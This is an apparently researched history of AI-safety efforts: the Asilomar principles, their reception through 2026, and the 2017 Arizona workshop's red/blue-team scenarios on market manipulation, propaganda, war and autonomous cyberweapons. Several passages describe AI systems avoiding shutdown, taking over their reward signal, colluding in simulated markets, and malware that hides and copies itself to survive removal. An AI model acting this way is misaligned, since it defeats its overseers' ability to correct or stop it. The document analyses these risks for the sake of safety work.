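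These mistakes would do more harm in more capable systems. Writing out everything people value may be impossible, and a system that learns from a reward signal might take control of the signal instead of doing the task. The paper therefore suggests studying systems that infer people's preferences from their behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). Some recipients of FLI grants, which Musk's $10 million gift made possible, took up this work. *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017) summarises two of their approaches. Stuart Russell wanted people to teach machines by demonstration, while Owain Evans pointed out that human actions are often inconsistent, so a machine would have to allow for human biases.

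**Security** means preventing outsiders from manipulating a system. In the short term, Russell and colleagues want AI to help detect intruders, analyse malware and find weaknesses in other programs. They expect attackers to use AI too. In the long term, the danger may also come from the AI system itself, so they propose studying "containers" that would limit what an unreliable system could do. Developing a system and its container together might work better.

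**Control** concerns how an engineer who has built the wrong system can fix it. For vehicles and weapons, the short-term problem is how a machine can hand a task back to a person in time. The long-term problem is that a system may avoid being shut down even though nobody designed it to preserve itself. A system choosing the best way to finish a task will usually do better if it stays on and has more information and resources. Russell and colleagues want research on "corrigible" systems, which would accept shutdown or a change of goals, and on goals of limited scope.

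By 2017 some researchers thought they had a promising approach to corrigibility. As Slate Star Codex explains it, a machine could treat its rewards as incomplete evidence about what people want. It might then let a person switch it off, because the person might have a good reason it didn't know about. The technical experts at Asilomar seemed to think this possible but expected it to require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up.

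### How FLI drafted the Asilomar principles

The Asilomar conference followed a two-day workshop for the Future of Life Institute's grant recipients in January 2017. The conference drew a wider group than the Puerto Rico meeting, including people from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union, and the economist Jeffrey Sachs. The institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, all then involved with OpenAI, a young AI laboratory that Altman and Musk had helped to found.

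The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the institute tried to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about managing them, and reduced the list to a draft by looking for overlaps. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily. Small groups then discussed it at Asilomar, adding new principles and sometimes writing several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on each version and kept only principles that at least 90% supported.

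Slate Star Codex describes a less orderly process at the lunch session where participants worked on the wording. Alexander thought most of the proposals were "generic platitudes", and some people rolled their eyes at the exercise while others became emotionally invested in it. His own table had a calm, clear discussion led by a Harvard philosophy professor, but Alexander heard that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". He also thought the conference had created common knowledge that everybody valued research on aligning AI with human goals, whether or not everybody really did.

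Each principle needed the support of 90% of participants, but the share who accepted the whole list could have been lower. If every participant had an independent one-in-ten chance of rejecting each principle, only about 9% (0.9²³) would have accepted all 23. The actual share was probably much higher, since the same few sceptics may have rejected several principles and some principles may have had nearly unanimous support. The threshold also favoured vague wording. Almost everyone can accept that developers should cooperate on safety, but more than a tenth of participants would easily have objected to a rule that named an inspector and a penalty.

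### Which principles concern catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups its 23 principles under three headings, with five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues.

The principles on longer-term issues are the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, and principle 20 recommends planning for profound change. Under principle 21, catastrophic and existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, require efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. Principle 23 supports developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

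Several earlier principles also relate to catastrophic risk: teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (principle 5), people should decide what to delegate to machines (principle 16), and an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided (principle 18).

In an interview with Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*, the philosopher Patrick Lin, who signed the list, questioned the word "commensurate". He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a probability of 0.000001%. With a population of eight billion, this comes to 80 expected deaths. Someone who also counted 10¹⁶ possible future people would get 100 million. The two results would justify very different budgets, and principle 21 is compatible with both.

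### Dangers without a course of events

Neither conference produced scenarios like those the Arizona participants discussed in February 2017. The research paper comes closest, with its examples of the vacuum cleaner and the system that avoids shutdown, but these are mechanisms with one or two steps. They leave out who deployed the system, what happened first, who noticed and who could have intervened. In his account of the Asilomar discussions, Alexander describes two teams racing towards superintelligence, each tempted to skip safety tests because the winner might gain enormous power, but he does not describe what goes wrong as a result.

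The workshop for grant recipients included a "red-team" panel. According to FLI, Amodei, Yudkowsky and three others discussed what could go wrong with AI of human-level generality and how to avoid it. However, the programme describes a panel discussion with no opposing team or written scenario.

Researchers can often choose topics knowing only the general class of danger. They can study shutdown, for example, without knowing which company will build the dangerous system. People who might have to respond to an accident need more detail, including what they would see and how long they would have. Meeting organizers who want nearly everyone to agree also have a reason to leave out such detail, because each added step in a scenario gives participants something else to dispute.

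### Objections and replies

Some critics thought that safety research was hostile to the field of AI. Russell and colleagues rejected the label "anti-AI" and argued that researchers have a duty to make their work beneficial. They had a good case, since most of their proposals would make AI systems more reliable and therefore more useful.

Other critics found the Asilomar principles too vague or too narrow. Principle 8 requires AI systems used in court to give a "satisfactory" explanation that a "competent human authority" can check. Mind Matters (2021) asked who would count as competent and by what standard, and objected to experts reviewing the work of other experts. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) thought the transparency principles were much too narrow because they covered only accidents and court decisions, while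 many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes the principles as "aspirational goals" and material for discussion rather than binding rules, and the institute set up a public page inviting people to disagree. These modest aims are a reasonable defence of broad wording in 2017, but only if someone later turns the goals into rules.

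Lin doubted that the field could enforce anything on its own. He told Conn that doctors, lawyers and architects have licences and a shared professional identity, whereas anyone who can write code can work on AI. He thought principles were much better than nothing but would be a poor "primary line of defense". He still signed, because FLI had consolidated the many lists that other groups were publishing.

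Another weakness was the narrow guest list. FLI says its meetings bring together experts "from across the globe", but Slate Star Codex reports that most attendees at Asilomar were Americans and Europeans, and that they realised they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. A principle against racing has much less force if some of the likely competitors had no part in writing it.

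Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the principles, worried that principle 19 would distract people from nearer problems. He feared job losses more than a machine that turned on people by itself, and he also feared a terrorist programming an AI system to kill. FLI published his criticism beside the principle. Roman Yampolskiy, another signatory, answered the general worry by pointing to cryptography, where engineers prepare for the worst case. The principles give more space to privacy, liberty and shared prosperity than to superintelligence, so it is hard to accuse them of neglecting present harms. But a few frightening principles could still dominate public debate and draw attention away from those harms, as Weld feared.

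### The principles by 2026

FLI describes the Asilomar principles as among the most influential in AI governance. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) records a resolution supporting them as guiding values and gives its adoption date as November 2024. Such a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and imposes no duties on companies.

States have made little progress towards a treaty that would give principle 18 legal force. FLI reported that ministers and United Nations officials at a New York forum in September 2026 were still urging governments to start negotiating on autonomous weapons that November.

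Principle 5, on racing, has fared badly. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all attended Asilomar, and each went on to lead a company competing to build the most capable AI: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Leaders of these companies signed a statement, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the companies kept competing to build more powerful systems. In March 2023 FLI asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but they did not.

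FLI's August 2026 newsletter covers a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for an option to slow down. The request suggests that many people in the industry didn't think the companies had an adequate way to slow down together. Principle 5, agreed at Asilomar nine years earlier, called for developers to cooperate but included no procedure for doing so.

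FLI has since taken a much stricter position on superintelligence. Principle 23 would allow people to build it for the common good, but in a September 2025 statement FLI called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, compared with 5,720 for the principles.

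## The Arizona workshop of February 2017: organisers, participants and procedure

From 24 to 26 February 2017, a few weeks after the Asilomar meeting, a smaller group met at Arizona State University (ASU) in Tempe to debate six written scenarios. For each one, a red team looked for ways to make the outcome worse and a blue team looked for ways to prevent it. The group did not have to approve a joint text, unlike the Asilomar participants, who had agreed on principles without working out how a catastrophe might unfold.

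The workshop's full title was "Challenges of Artificial Intelligence: Envisioning and Addressing Adverse Outcomes". The organisers used "adverse outcome" to mean the harm at the end of a scenario. The term covered stock market manipulation as well as a large war, so the harm didn't have to be catastrophic.

### The organisers and their aims

Eric Horvitz by then ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. Lawrence Krauss, a theoretical physicist, directed the Origins Project, the ASU programme that hosted the workshop. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, had co-founded Skype and later helped found CSER and FLI, according to ASU News' *Will we control artificial intelligence or will it control us?* Krauss and Tallinn were also sponsors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to catastrophe.

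Planning had begun about two years earlier, around the time of the Puerto Rico conference. Krauss told Bloomberg (in a report republished by TechCentral) that some of the project's gloomier backers had seemed to find Horvitz too positive. Horvitz expected AI to bring great benefits, and he gave this as his reason for studying the worst cases. "To maximally gain from the upside", he said, people had to think through possible outcomes in more detail than before. He also thought AI would earn public confidence only if researchers fully aired and addressed all concerns.

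The workshop was closed, but the three organisers were due to hold a public debate, "The Future of Artificial Intelligence – Who's in Control?", in a university auditorium on the Saturday evening. Tickets cost $12 to $45, and students got in free. Krauss told ASU News that the purpose was not to generate fear, because AI could be "a marvelous boon for humankind".

According to Bloomberg, the organisers hoped that the workshop would start conversations, raise awareness, combine ideas from different disciplines and produce solutions. The first three goals are so broad that almost any well-attended meeting could claim to have met them. Arizona State University's Origins Project sets more specific goals for two of the six topics in the briefing packet. Participants discussing financial markets were to identify useful monitoring and regulation, and those discussing propaganda were to look for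 "potential blueprints for institutional interventions". For the other four topics, the Origins Project lists only discussion questions.

### Who took part

The ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Scientific Workshop* (2017) lists 29 participants and nine observers, seven of them from ASU. The total of 38 is close to the "some 40" people Bloomberg reported. The table groups the 29 participants by the first institution given for each.

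| Kind of institution | Participants | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Host university | 5 | ASU, including the Origins Project |
| Other US universities | 7 | Brown, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Michigan, Pittsburgh, Tufts, and California at Santa Barbara |
| Organisations concerned with catastrophic risk | 7 | CSER (3), Future of Humanity Institute, FLI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
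| Microsoft | 4 | Microsoft Research |
| Government and military bodies | 3 | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence |
| Others | 3 | OpenAI, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Ledger Labs |

DARPA funds high-risk research for the US military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigns for civil liberties online, and Ledger Labs was a blockchain company. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was previously called the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked in 2008.

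Four of the 29 had served on the AAAI panel: Horvitz, Bart Selman, Greg Cooper and Michael Wellman. Three contributors couldn't attend: Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and David McAllester, who had also served on that panel. The Origins Project credits Musk and Russell with ideas for the scenario about war, and McAllester with ideas about propaganda and about dependence on AI.

The participant from OpenAI was Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar bios* (2017) describes him as a research scientist and a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In Arizona the organisers put him on the blue team for both scenarios about loss of control. He later co-authored the 2018 report on malicious use of AI, as did three other participants: Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER.

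### Who was missing

The participant list included nobody from Google (including DeepMind) or Facebook, although both were leading developers of AI. One scenario concerned manipulation of what people read online, so an engineer from a search or social media company could have told the teams what the company already monitored and what it could change.

The same gap appears in other topics. The list included no bank, stock exchange or financial regulator for the markets scenario, and no hospital or health insurer for the one about medical AI. Academics can know a lot about these fields, as Wellman did, having written about the ethics of automated trading. But a blue team that proposes a new rule for exchanges also needs to know whether a regulator has the data and legal powers to enforce it.

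The guest list was strongest in computer security, where academics worked alongside people from DARPA, US intelligence and NATO. John Launchbury, director of one of DARPA's offices, told Bloomberg that he hoped the presence of policy figures would lead to agreements on cyberwar, automated weapons and robot troops. Such agreements would need adversaries to sign them, but nobody on the list came from a Chinese or Russian institution.

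### How homework became six scenarios

Bloomberg reported that the organisers gave participants homework, asking each to submit a worst-case scenario set five to 25 years in the future (2022 to 2042). The scenario had to rely on technology that already existed or seemed possible. The lower limit discourages people from describing a recent cyberattack again, and the upper limit rules out events so distant that nobody can say which institutions will exist.

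The organisers didn't apply the range strictly. The scenario about medical AI continues to 2050, eight years past the upper limit. The descriptions also varied in detail, as the organisers conceded in their email to participants, *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop* (Krauss, 2017). The packet has one page on financial markets, two each on war and on a runaway computer scheduler, four on medical AI, and five each on propaganda and cyberattack. Teams with a short description had to invent more of the story before they could look for a step to block.

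Accounts differ on how the scenarios and panel leaders were chosen. According to Bloomberg, the people who had submitted the "winning" scenarios led the panels. The University of Michigan's *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop* likewise says the organisers chose several of the scenarios participants had devised. But the organisers told participants that they had grouped the write-ups and other material, including their own reflections, into six areas and then specified one adverse outcome in each. They said they had assigned the chairs based on "our sense for interests and backgrounds".

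The credits in the packet help reconcile these accounts. In five of the six areas the chair is also a named contributor: Wellman on markets, Avin on propaganda, Kathleen Fisher of Tufts University on cyberattack, Ó hÉigeartaigh on the scheduler and Gireeja Ranade of Microsoft on medical AI. Selman chaired the sixth, on war, which is credited to Horvitz, Musk, Russell and "others". Writing about a subject is a good sign of interest in it, so Bloomberg's version is roughly right about who led the sessions. The word "winning" is misleading, because most of the texts combine several people's ideas and Horvitz, an organiser, contributed to two of them.

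What seems to be an earlier draft of the team list does not include Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whom Arizona State University's Origins Project later put on two teams. It also has no marked focus in the areas with more than one topic. In the final packet, the focus of the fifth area is "Runaway Resource Monopoly", with "Self-Improvement, Shift of Objectives" listed below it, so the intelligence explosion was a secondary topic in Arizona.

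### What the two teams had to do

The organisers asked the red team to prepare ideas for "increasing the cost, duration, or inability to address the outcome". Its members could invent a mechanism, such as a way for malware to hide, or argue that a proposed defence would fail.

The blue team had to stop the outcome, make it less likely or reduce its harm. Its members could propose anything from better designs and best practices to regulation and treaties. The organisers also asked them what evidence might "provide an alert or early warning" in time for people to prepare. The scenario's sequence of steps helps answer this question, because signs of the early steps can warn of the later ones.

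Each team had four or five members. The organisers told participants that everyone would serve on teams for two outcomes. If chairing counts as an assignment, the packet lists two assignments for 26 of the 29 people, three for the physicist Frank Wilczek, and one each for Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft.

Only six people served on both red and blue teams. Launchbury, for example, was on the blue team for war and the red team for cyberattack. People from CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had nine places on red teams and one on a blue team. The organisers may have put them on red teams because they had the most practice at imagining disasters. As a result, those who worried most about AI seldom had to design a defence and hear others attack it.

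### The timetable

The email went out on Monday 20 February, four days before the workshop began. The organisers asked each chair to share an overview presentation by Thursday evening if possible, so participants had little time to study the scenarios they hadn't written.

The six groups were to meet one after another on Friday, from late morning to early afternoon, for 30 minutes each, so people with two assignments could attend both meetings. Groups could meet again after dinner. The main discussions took place on Saturday and on Sunday morning, and the organisers gave each scenario the same schedule.

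| Part of the session | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Presentation by the chair | 10 |
| Comments from the blue team | 15 |
| Comments from the red team | 15 |
| Open discussion among all participants | 45 |
| Total | 85 |

The organisers scheduled six 85-minute sessions, a total of eight and a half hours. The Friday meetings brought the time scheduled for work on the scenarios to eleven and a half hours.

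Four people sharing 15 minutes had less than four minutes each, enough to name a countermeasure and say why it might work but not to test it in technical detail. The longest part of each session was the open discussion, which suited the aim of mixing disciplines because a lawyer or a physicist could question a proposal that the computer scientists took for granted.

The blue team spoke first, so the red team could attack its proposals directly, and the blue team had no set time to reply before the open discussion. The timetable is closer to a debate between two panels than to a game, since it has no moves or turns and no rule for deciding what happens next. Bloomberg, however, described the event as "doomsday games" in which the teams played out scenarios. The organisers thanked people for joining "this experiment".

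### How the documents became public

Krauss told Bloomberg that the Origins Project planned to publish material from the closed sessions, but the packet, the participant list and the email became public in another way. Less than two hours after the email went out, Krauss forwarded it with two attachments to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, adding only "fyi".

The House Oversight Committee released 20,000 pages from Epstein's estate on 12 November 2025 (*Oversight Committee Releases Additional Epstein Estate Documents*, 2025). They include two versions of the workshop's team list, numbered 011284 and 014697. The fuller papers followed under the Epstein Files Transparency Act, a US law signed that month. The Department of Justice (2025) began releasing files under the act in December. On 30 January 2026 it added several more collections (CBS News, *Massive trove of Epstein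 files released by DOJ*), including Data Set 9, which contains the packet and the participant list.

The briefing packet is numbered EFTA00287327 to EFTA00287346, the participant list EFTA00287347 and EFTA00287348, and the email EFTA00664234 and EFTA00664235. The Department of Justice warns that the search function of its official collection, the *Epstein Library*, may be unreliable for some material. Independent websites reproduce the text of all three documents, with character-recognition errors such as "laan" for "Jaan".

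All three documents date from before the main discussions began on Saturday, so they are good evidence of what the organisers asked for but not of what anyone said. The organisers revised the surviving participant list on 24 February, the first day of the workshop, so it isn't the copy Krauss forwarded on the 20th.

The participants' names are in these files because they accepted an invitation to a workshop on AI. This is not evidence that they had any link to Epstein, who is on neither the participant list nor the observer list.

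## Four Arizona scenarios of misuse and conflict: markets, information, war and cyberattack

Four of the six scenarios in the Arizona briefing packet, on stock markets, propaganda, war and cyberattack, start with people or states using AI against each other. The propaganda scenario lists steps and the cyberattack scenario contains several overlapping stories, but the market and war scenarios describe a danger without following a single course of events from beginning to end.

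The scenarios can be compared with events up to late 2026 on three separate points: capability, harm and catastrophe. The capability has arrived if someone has shown, even in a simulation, that an AI system can do what the scenario requires. The harm has occurred if people have suffered that kind of damage outside a test. The catastrophe has occurred only if the damage has reached the scale at the end of the scenario, such as a large war or an unusable internet.

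### Markets: manipulators that adapt

Michael Wellman's scenario starts from trading as it was in 2017. Buyers and sellers met almost entirely over computer networks, and data arrived too fast for people to read. Quick reactions were so valuable that firms had a strong incentive to take "slow humans" out of trading decisions, according to Arizona State University's Origins Project.

Market manipulation was already common. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders, intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. Other traders react to the false demand, the price moves, and the spoofer profits. The contributors feared that AI would let manipulators attack many markets at once and change tactics whenever the authorities learned to recognise the old ones. Markets would become less efficient and, in the worst case, stop performing their basic economic functions. The text gives no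 date or intermediate steps. One of its two references is *The Fear Index*, a thriller by Robert Harris about an AI system at a hedge fund.

The scenario depends most on the manipulator's ability to keep escaping detection. Speed alone wouldn't be enough, because surveillance software is fast too and an exchange can suspend trading. Investigators can learn to recognize a fixed trick because it leaves the same pattern in the exchange's records each time, but a system that invented a new trick after each failure would be much harder to catch.

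In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) summarises evidence that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, didn't trigger the crash but amplified it as willing buyers and sellers disappeared.

Economists have since studied whether trading programs can learn to exploit a market together without anyone telling them to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated speculators that had private information about an asset and learned through trial and error guided by a reward (reinforcement learning). The programs earned more than they would have under competition, although they had no agreement and could not communicate.

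Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. In a market with little random trading, the programs learned to trade less aggressively and to punish a rival when the price suggested that the rival had traded too aggressively. In noisier markets, the programs shared a mistake. After losing money on a large order through bad luck, they stopped placing such orders for good, even though the orders would have been profitable on average. Goldstein (2026) calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less informative and the asset harder to trade.

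These results fall short of Wellman's scenario because holding back is not deception. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* comes closer. In its simulations, programs that could plan ahead learned a strategy that nobody had designed. They pushed a price up together, which drew in feedback traders, who buy because a price has risen. The programs then sold together, and the price collapsed.

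Critics dispute the word "collusion" for such behaviour. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, which the economists themselves say is absent. The dispute is partly about words, but a regulator needs to know whether the programs deter each other from competing or have merely settled into a profitable pattern, because the remedies differ.

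Tran and Yu (2026) designed a test for this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copy a running simulated market, force one program in the copy to undercut its rival, and compare the rival's behavior with its behavior in the original. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81 and the researchers make one of them charge 1.63. If the other also cuts its price, cheating may not be profitable and the high price is stable. If the other does nothing, nobody is enforcing the high price.

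Profits and prices alone can't show this. In Tran and Yu's trading market, two traders know the asset's value and each orders a multiple b of that value. Smaller orders move the price less, so a cartel would trade less than competitors. An index of cartel-like behaviour runs from 0 for ordinary competition to 1 for a full cartel. For two traders who never change b, it is

Δ = 4 × (1 − √2 × b / s),

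where s is the depth of the market, meaning how much random trading it has to hide in. One small language model learned simply to order the number in its prompt, so b was 1. At a depth of 2 the formula gives 1.17, which looks like a cartel. The same habit at a depth of 1 gives −1.66, which looks like unusually fierce competition. The model ignored its rival completely, so neither reading says anything about collusion.

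Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices, without further training, and only one punished a rival for undercutting. This weakens the case that today's language models form cartels, but it does little to reduce concern about manipulation, since a manipulator doesn't need partners. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Zheng, 2026) reports a small pilot with cryptocurrency data in which simulated manipulators caused fewer episodes of market stress than programs that followed the crowd, but the episodes lasted longer.

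Real markets had changed less by late 2026. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that investors mostly used AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders in November still thought autonomous trading agents were a long way off.

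People outside banks could also use AI to trade. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes building a system that trades around the clock on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. AI agents reportedly operate more than 30% of the wallets on one such market, Polymarket. These markets are much smaller than stock exchanges, but they show how cheaply an outsider can now automate trading.

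The Bank of England's main worry was also somewhat different from Wellman's. It was testing whether AI agents would herd, meaning that they would all sell at once in a crisis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Herding can happen without a manipulator if many agents react alike. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, named collusion as another possible danger, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. He and Breeden both described what agents could do rather than anything they had done. The capability for coordinated manipulation has therefore been shown in simulations, but the evidence does not show that adaptive AI has yet manipulated a major market.

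### Information: persuasion and forgery

The propaganda scenario begins with advertising. Companies had learned to match adverts to individuals, and the contributors cited reports that political campaigns had done the same in recent US elections. They listed the following steps:

1. Personalised adverts remain very profitable for large online companies.
2. Newspapers and donation-funded sources such as Wikipedia earn no more than before, or less.
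3. More of these sources work with brokers who customise their content for each reader and share the advertising revenue.
4. Nobody can properly oversee billions of versions that change every hour, and some political and pharmaceutical content badly harms a minority of readers.

By the end of the scenario, people no longer share a picture of reality and can't act together on large problems. The contributors imagined that two people might see subtly different versions of the same Wikipedia article, and that leaders might come to believe their own propaganda. People might also adopt AI filters to protect themselves from manipulation. By communicating with each other, these filters might eventually control what their users believed.

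The scenario also covers forgery. The contributors thought it inevitable that fake audio and video would become indistinguishable from the real thing. They expected that by 2030 anyone could probably produce a four-paragraph email that read as though a close friend had written it. By about 2032, such tools might combine with self-improving malware and make it very hard to trust anything on the internet.

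The email forecast was, if anything, too cautious. By 2026 ordinary language models could write fluent letters in a requested style, and a few of the friend's real messages would help them imitate the tone. Predicting what the friend would mention is harder, and the contributors didn't say how much the forger would know. AI-generated content has also caused harm, including the scams and blackmail that Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 safety report.

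The propaganda scenario depends most on the assumption that AI can change the minds of large populations, and that the change lasts long enough to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of the first part. It reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

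The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

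The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people largely could not tell when a claim was false.

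The Arizona contributors expected the advantage to come from detailed inferences about each person's psychology, but in these experiments it seems to have come from the amount of information. A campaign may not need people's private data to persuade them. However, the targets had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which is much more attention than most people give to a political advert.

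AI also persuaded people to give more of their own money to charity. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and one with AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A shift of two points could still decide a close election, but a campaign would have to get millions of voters to have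 such conversations, perhaps repeatedly.

Getting that attention may be the harder task. The researchers point out that how often people see a message varies much more than how persuasive messages are. Whoever controls a popular chatbot or news feed already reaches many people, so the scenario's warning about concentrated power still holds. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies that build the models could gain influence by choosing which positions their systems argue for.

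Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold conversations with voters. AI can now write persuasive text, and some harm has followed. The experiments don't show that anyone has used this ability to control a whole population's beliefs, and useful mass communication on the internet has not ended.

### War: less time and more false signals

In the war scenario, two developments together could start a large war. As armed forces compete to sense and respond faster, people gradually lose their place in the decision. AI also makes it easier to produce false signals, such as a fabricated statement by a leader or faked evidence that weapons have been fired. Neither development is new in kind, and either would be dangerous by itself.

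A signal seems to show an enemy attacking or preparing to attack. It may be an honest error, or a third party may have forged it to make two rivals fight. Commanders have very little time, so they rely on automated analysis and respond before anyone has checked the signal properly. The other side then faces a real attack and responds in turn.

The contributors also described a less direct route, in which a government might attack because it believed that AI could blind its enemy's sensors or disable its weapons. Horvitz cited research that gave this some technical basis, in which a small alteration made a self-driving car's software read a stop sign as "yield", according to New Equipment Digest's *AI Scientists Gather to Plot Doomsday Scenarios (and Solutions)* (2017).

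A simple calculation shows why time to check matters. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. A warning system catches every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%.

If forgers make false alarms ten times as common, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 0.1%. The system would be right on more than 99.8% of days, but almost every alarm it raised would be false. An officer with an hour to respond can compare the alarm with other evidence, but may have to trust it if there is only a minute.

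The scenario therefore depends most on governments accepting such a short deadline, which they often don't have to do. A country can wait if its forces could survive a first strike and still retaliate, but it has a reason to automate if it fears losing its weapons within minutes. If AI made hidden weapons easier to find, more countries could come to fear such a loss, though the packet doesn't discuss this.

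The contributors doubted that US policy could withstand the pressure. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, keeps this standard and also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

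Neither version of the directive requires a person to approve every shot. The revised one exempts some defensive systems from senior review if an operator supervises them and they intercept attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually. This exception is sensible for a ship under missile attack, but it also supports the contributors' point that human control is harder to keep when there is less time to act.

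The directive leaves a larger gap because it governs weapons, while in the scenario a warning system or an analysis program may be what misleads the commander. A person may still give the order to fire, but a rule that keeps a human in charge of the weapon offers little protection if that person has one minute to decide and is relying on a convincing forgery.

Parts of the capability this scenario needs already exist. Generative models can produce the fake speech and video, and armed forces let machines react to some incoming attacks. Nobody has publicly traced the start of a war to AI-generated signals or an automated response, but governments keep many near-misses secret, so the public record is weak evidence about how close either has come to starting one. The packet gives no date for this scenario.

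### Cyberattack: software that chooses its own targets

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, which are the subject of the packet's longest conflict scenario. Kathleen Fisher, who presented the scenario, called the danger "malware on steroids that is AI-enabled", according to New Equipment Digest. Its report compares the danger to Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme and then spread beyond its target.

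In the main story, a state builds an "autonomous cyber warrior" to enter an enemy's most valuable networks. Those networks have little connection to the outside world, so the software can rarely get instructions from its makers. They give it a broadly worded mission and let it decide when to act. It hides, and it copies itself so that it can recover if defenders find one copy.

The software's isolation also makes it prone to error, because it can detect only the parts of the network that it has entered, which the packet calls a "worm's eye view". It might mistake an exercise for a real war, or attack a civilian flight control centre. Criminals might later obtain the technology and use it against banks and companies. Because its makers designed it to survive, it might be impossible to remove from the internet at a reasonable cost.

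The contributors gave almost as much attention to software meant for defence. An agent that protects a network might treat an administrator's routine maintenance as an attack. If someone wrongly specified which computers were friendly, the agent might spread to other organisations and defend them too. Two defensive agents might also mistake each other for enemies.

In the worst version, an arms race leads states and criminal groups to release systems that automatically find weaknesses, take over computers and retaliate against attackers. A conflict or chance sets off one of these systems, and the others join in. Some lose contact with their owners and continue on their own. Defenders can then stop the fighting only by taking essential parts of society offline for a long time.

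The contributors expected the first autonomous cyber warriors in less than 15 years, before 2032. Their evidence was a competition DARPA ran in August 2016, in which programs attacked and repaired software without human help. The winning program then came last in a tournament against people, but the contributors thought cyberattack would follow the pattern of chess and Go, where programs started out worse than people and soon overtook them.

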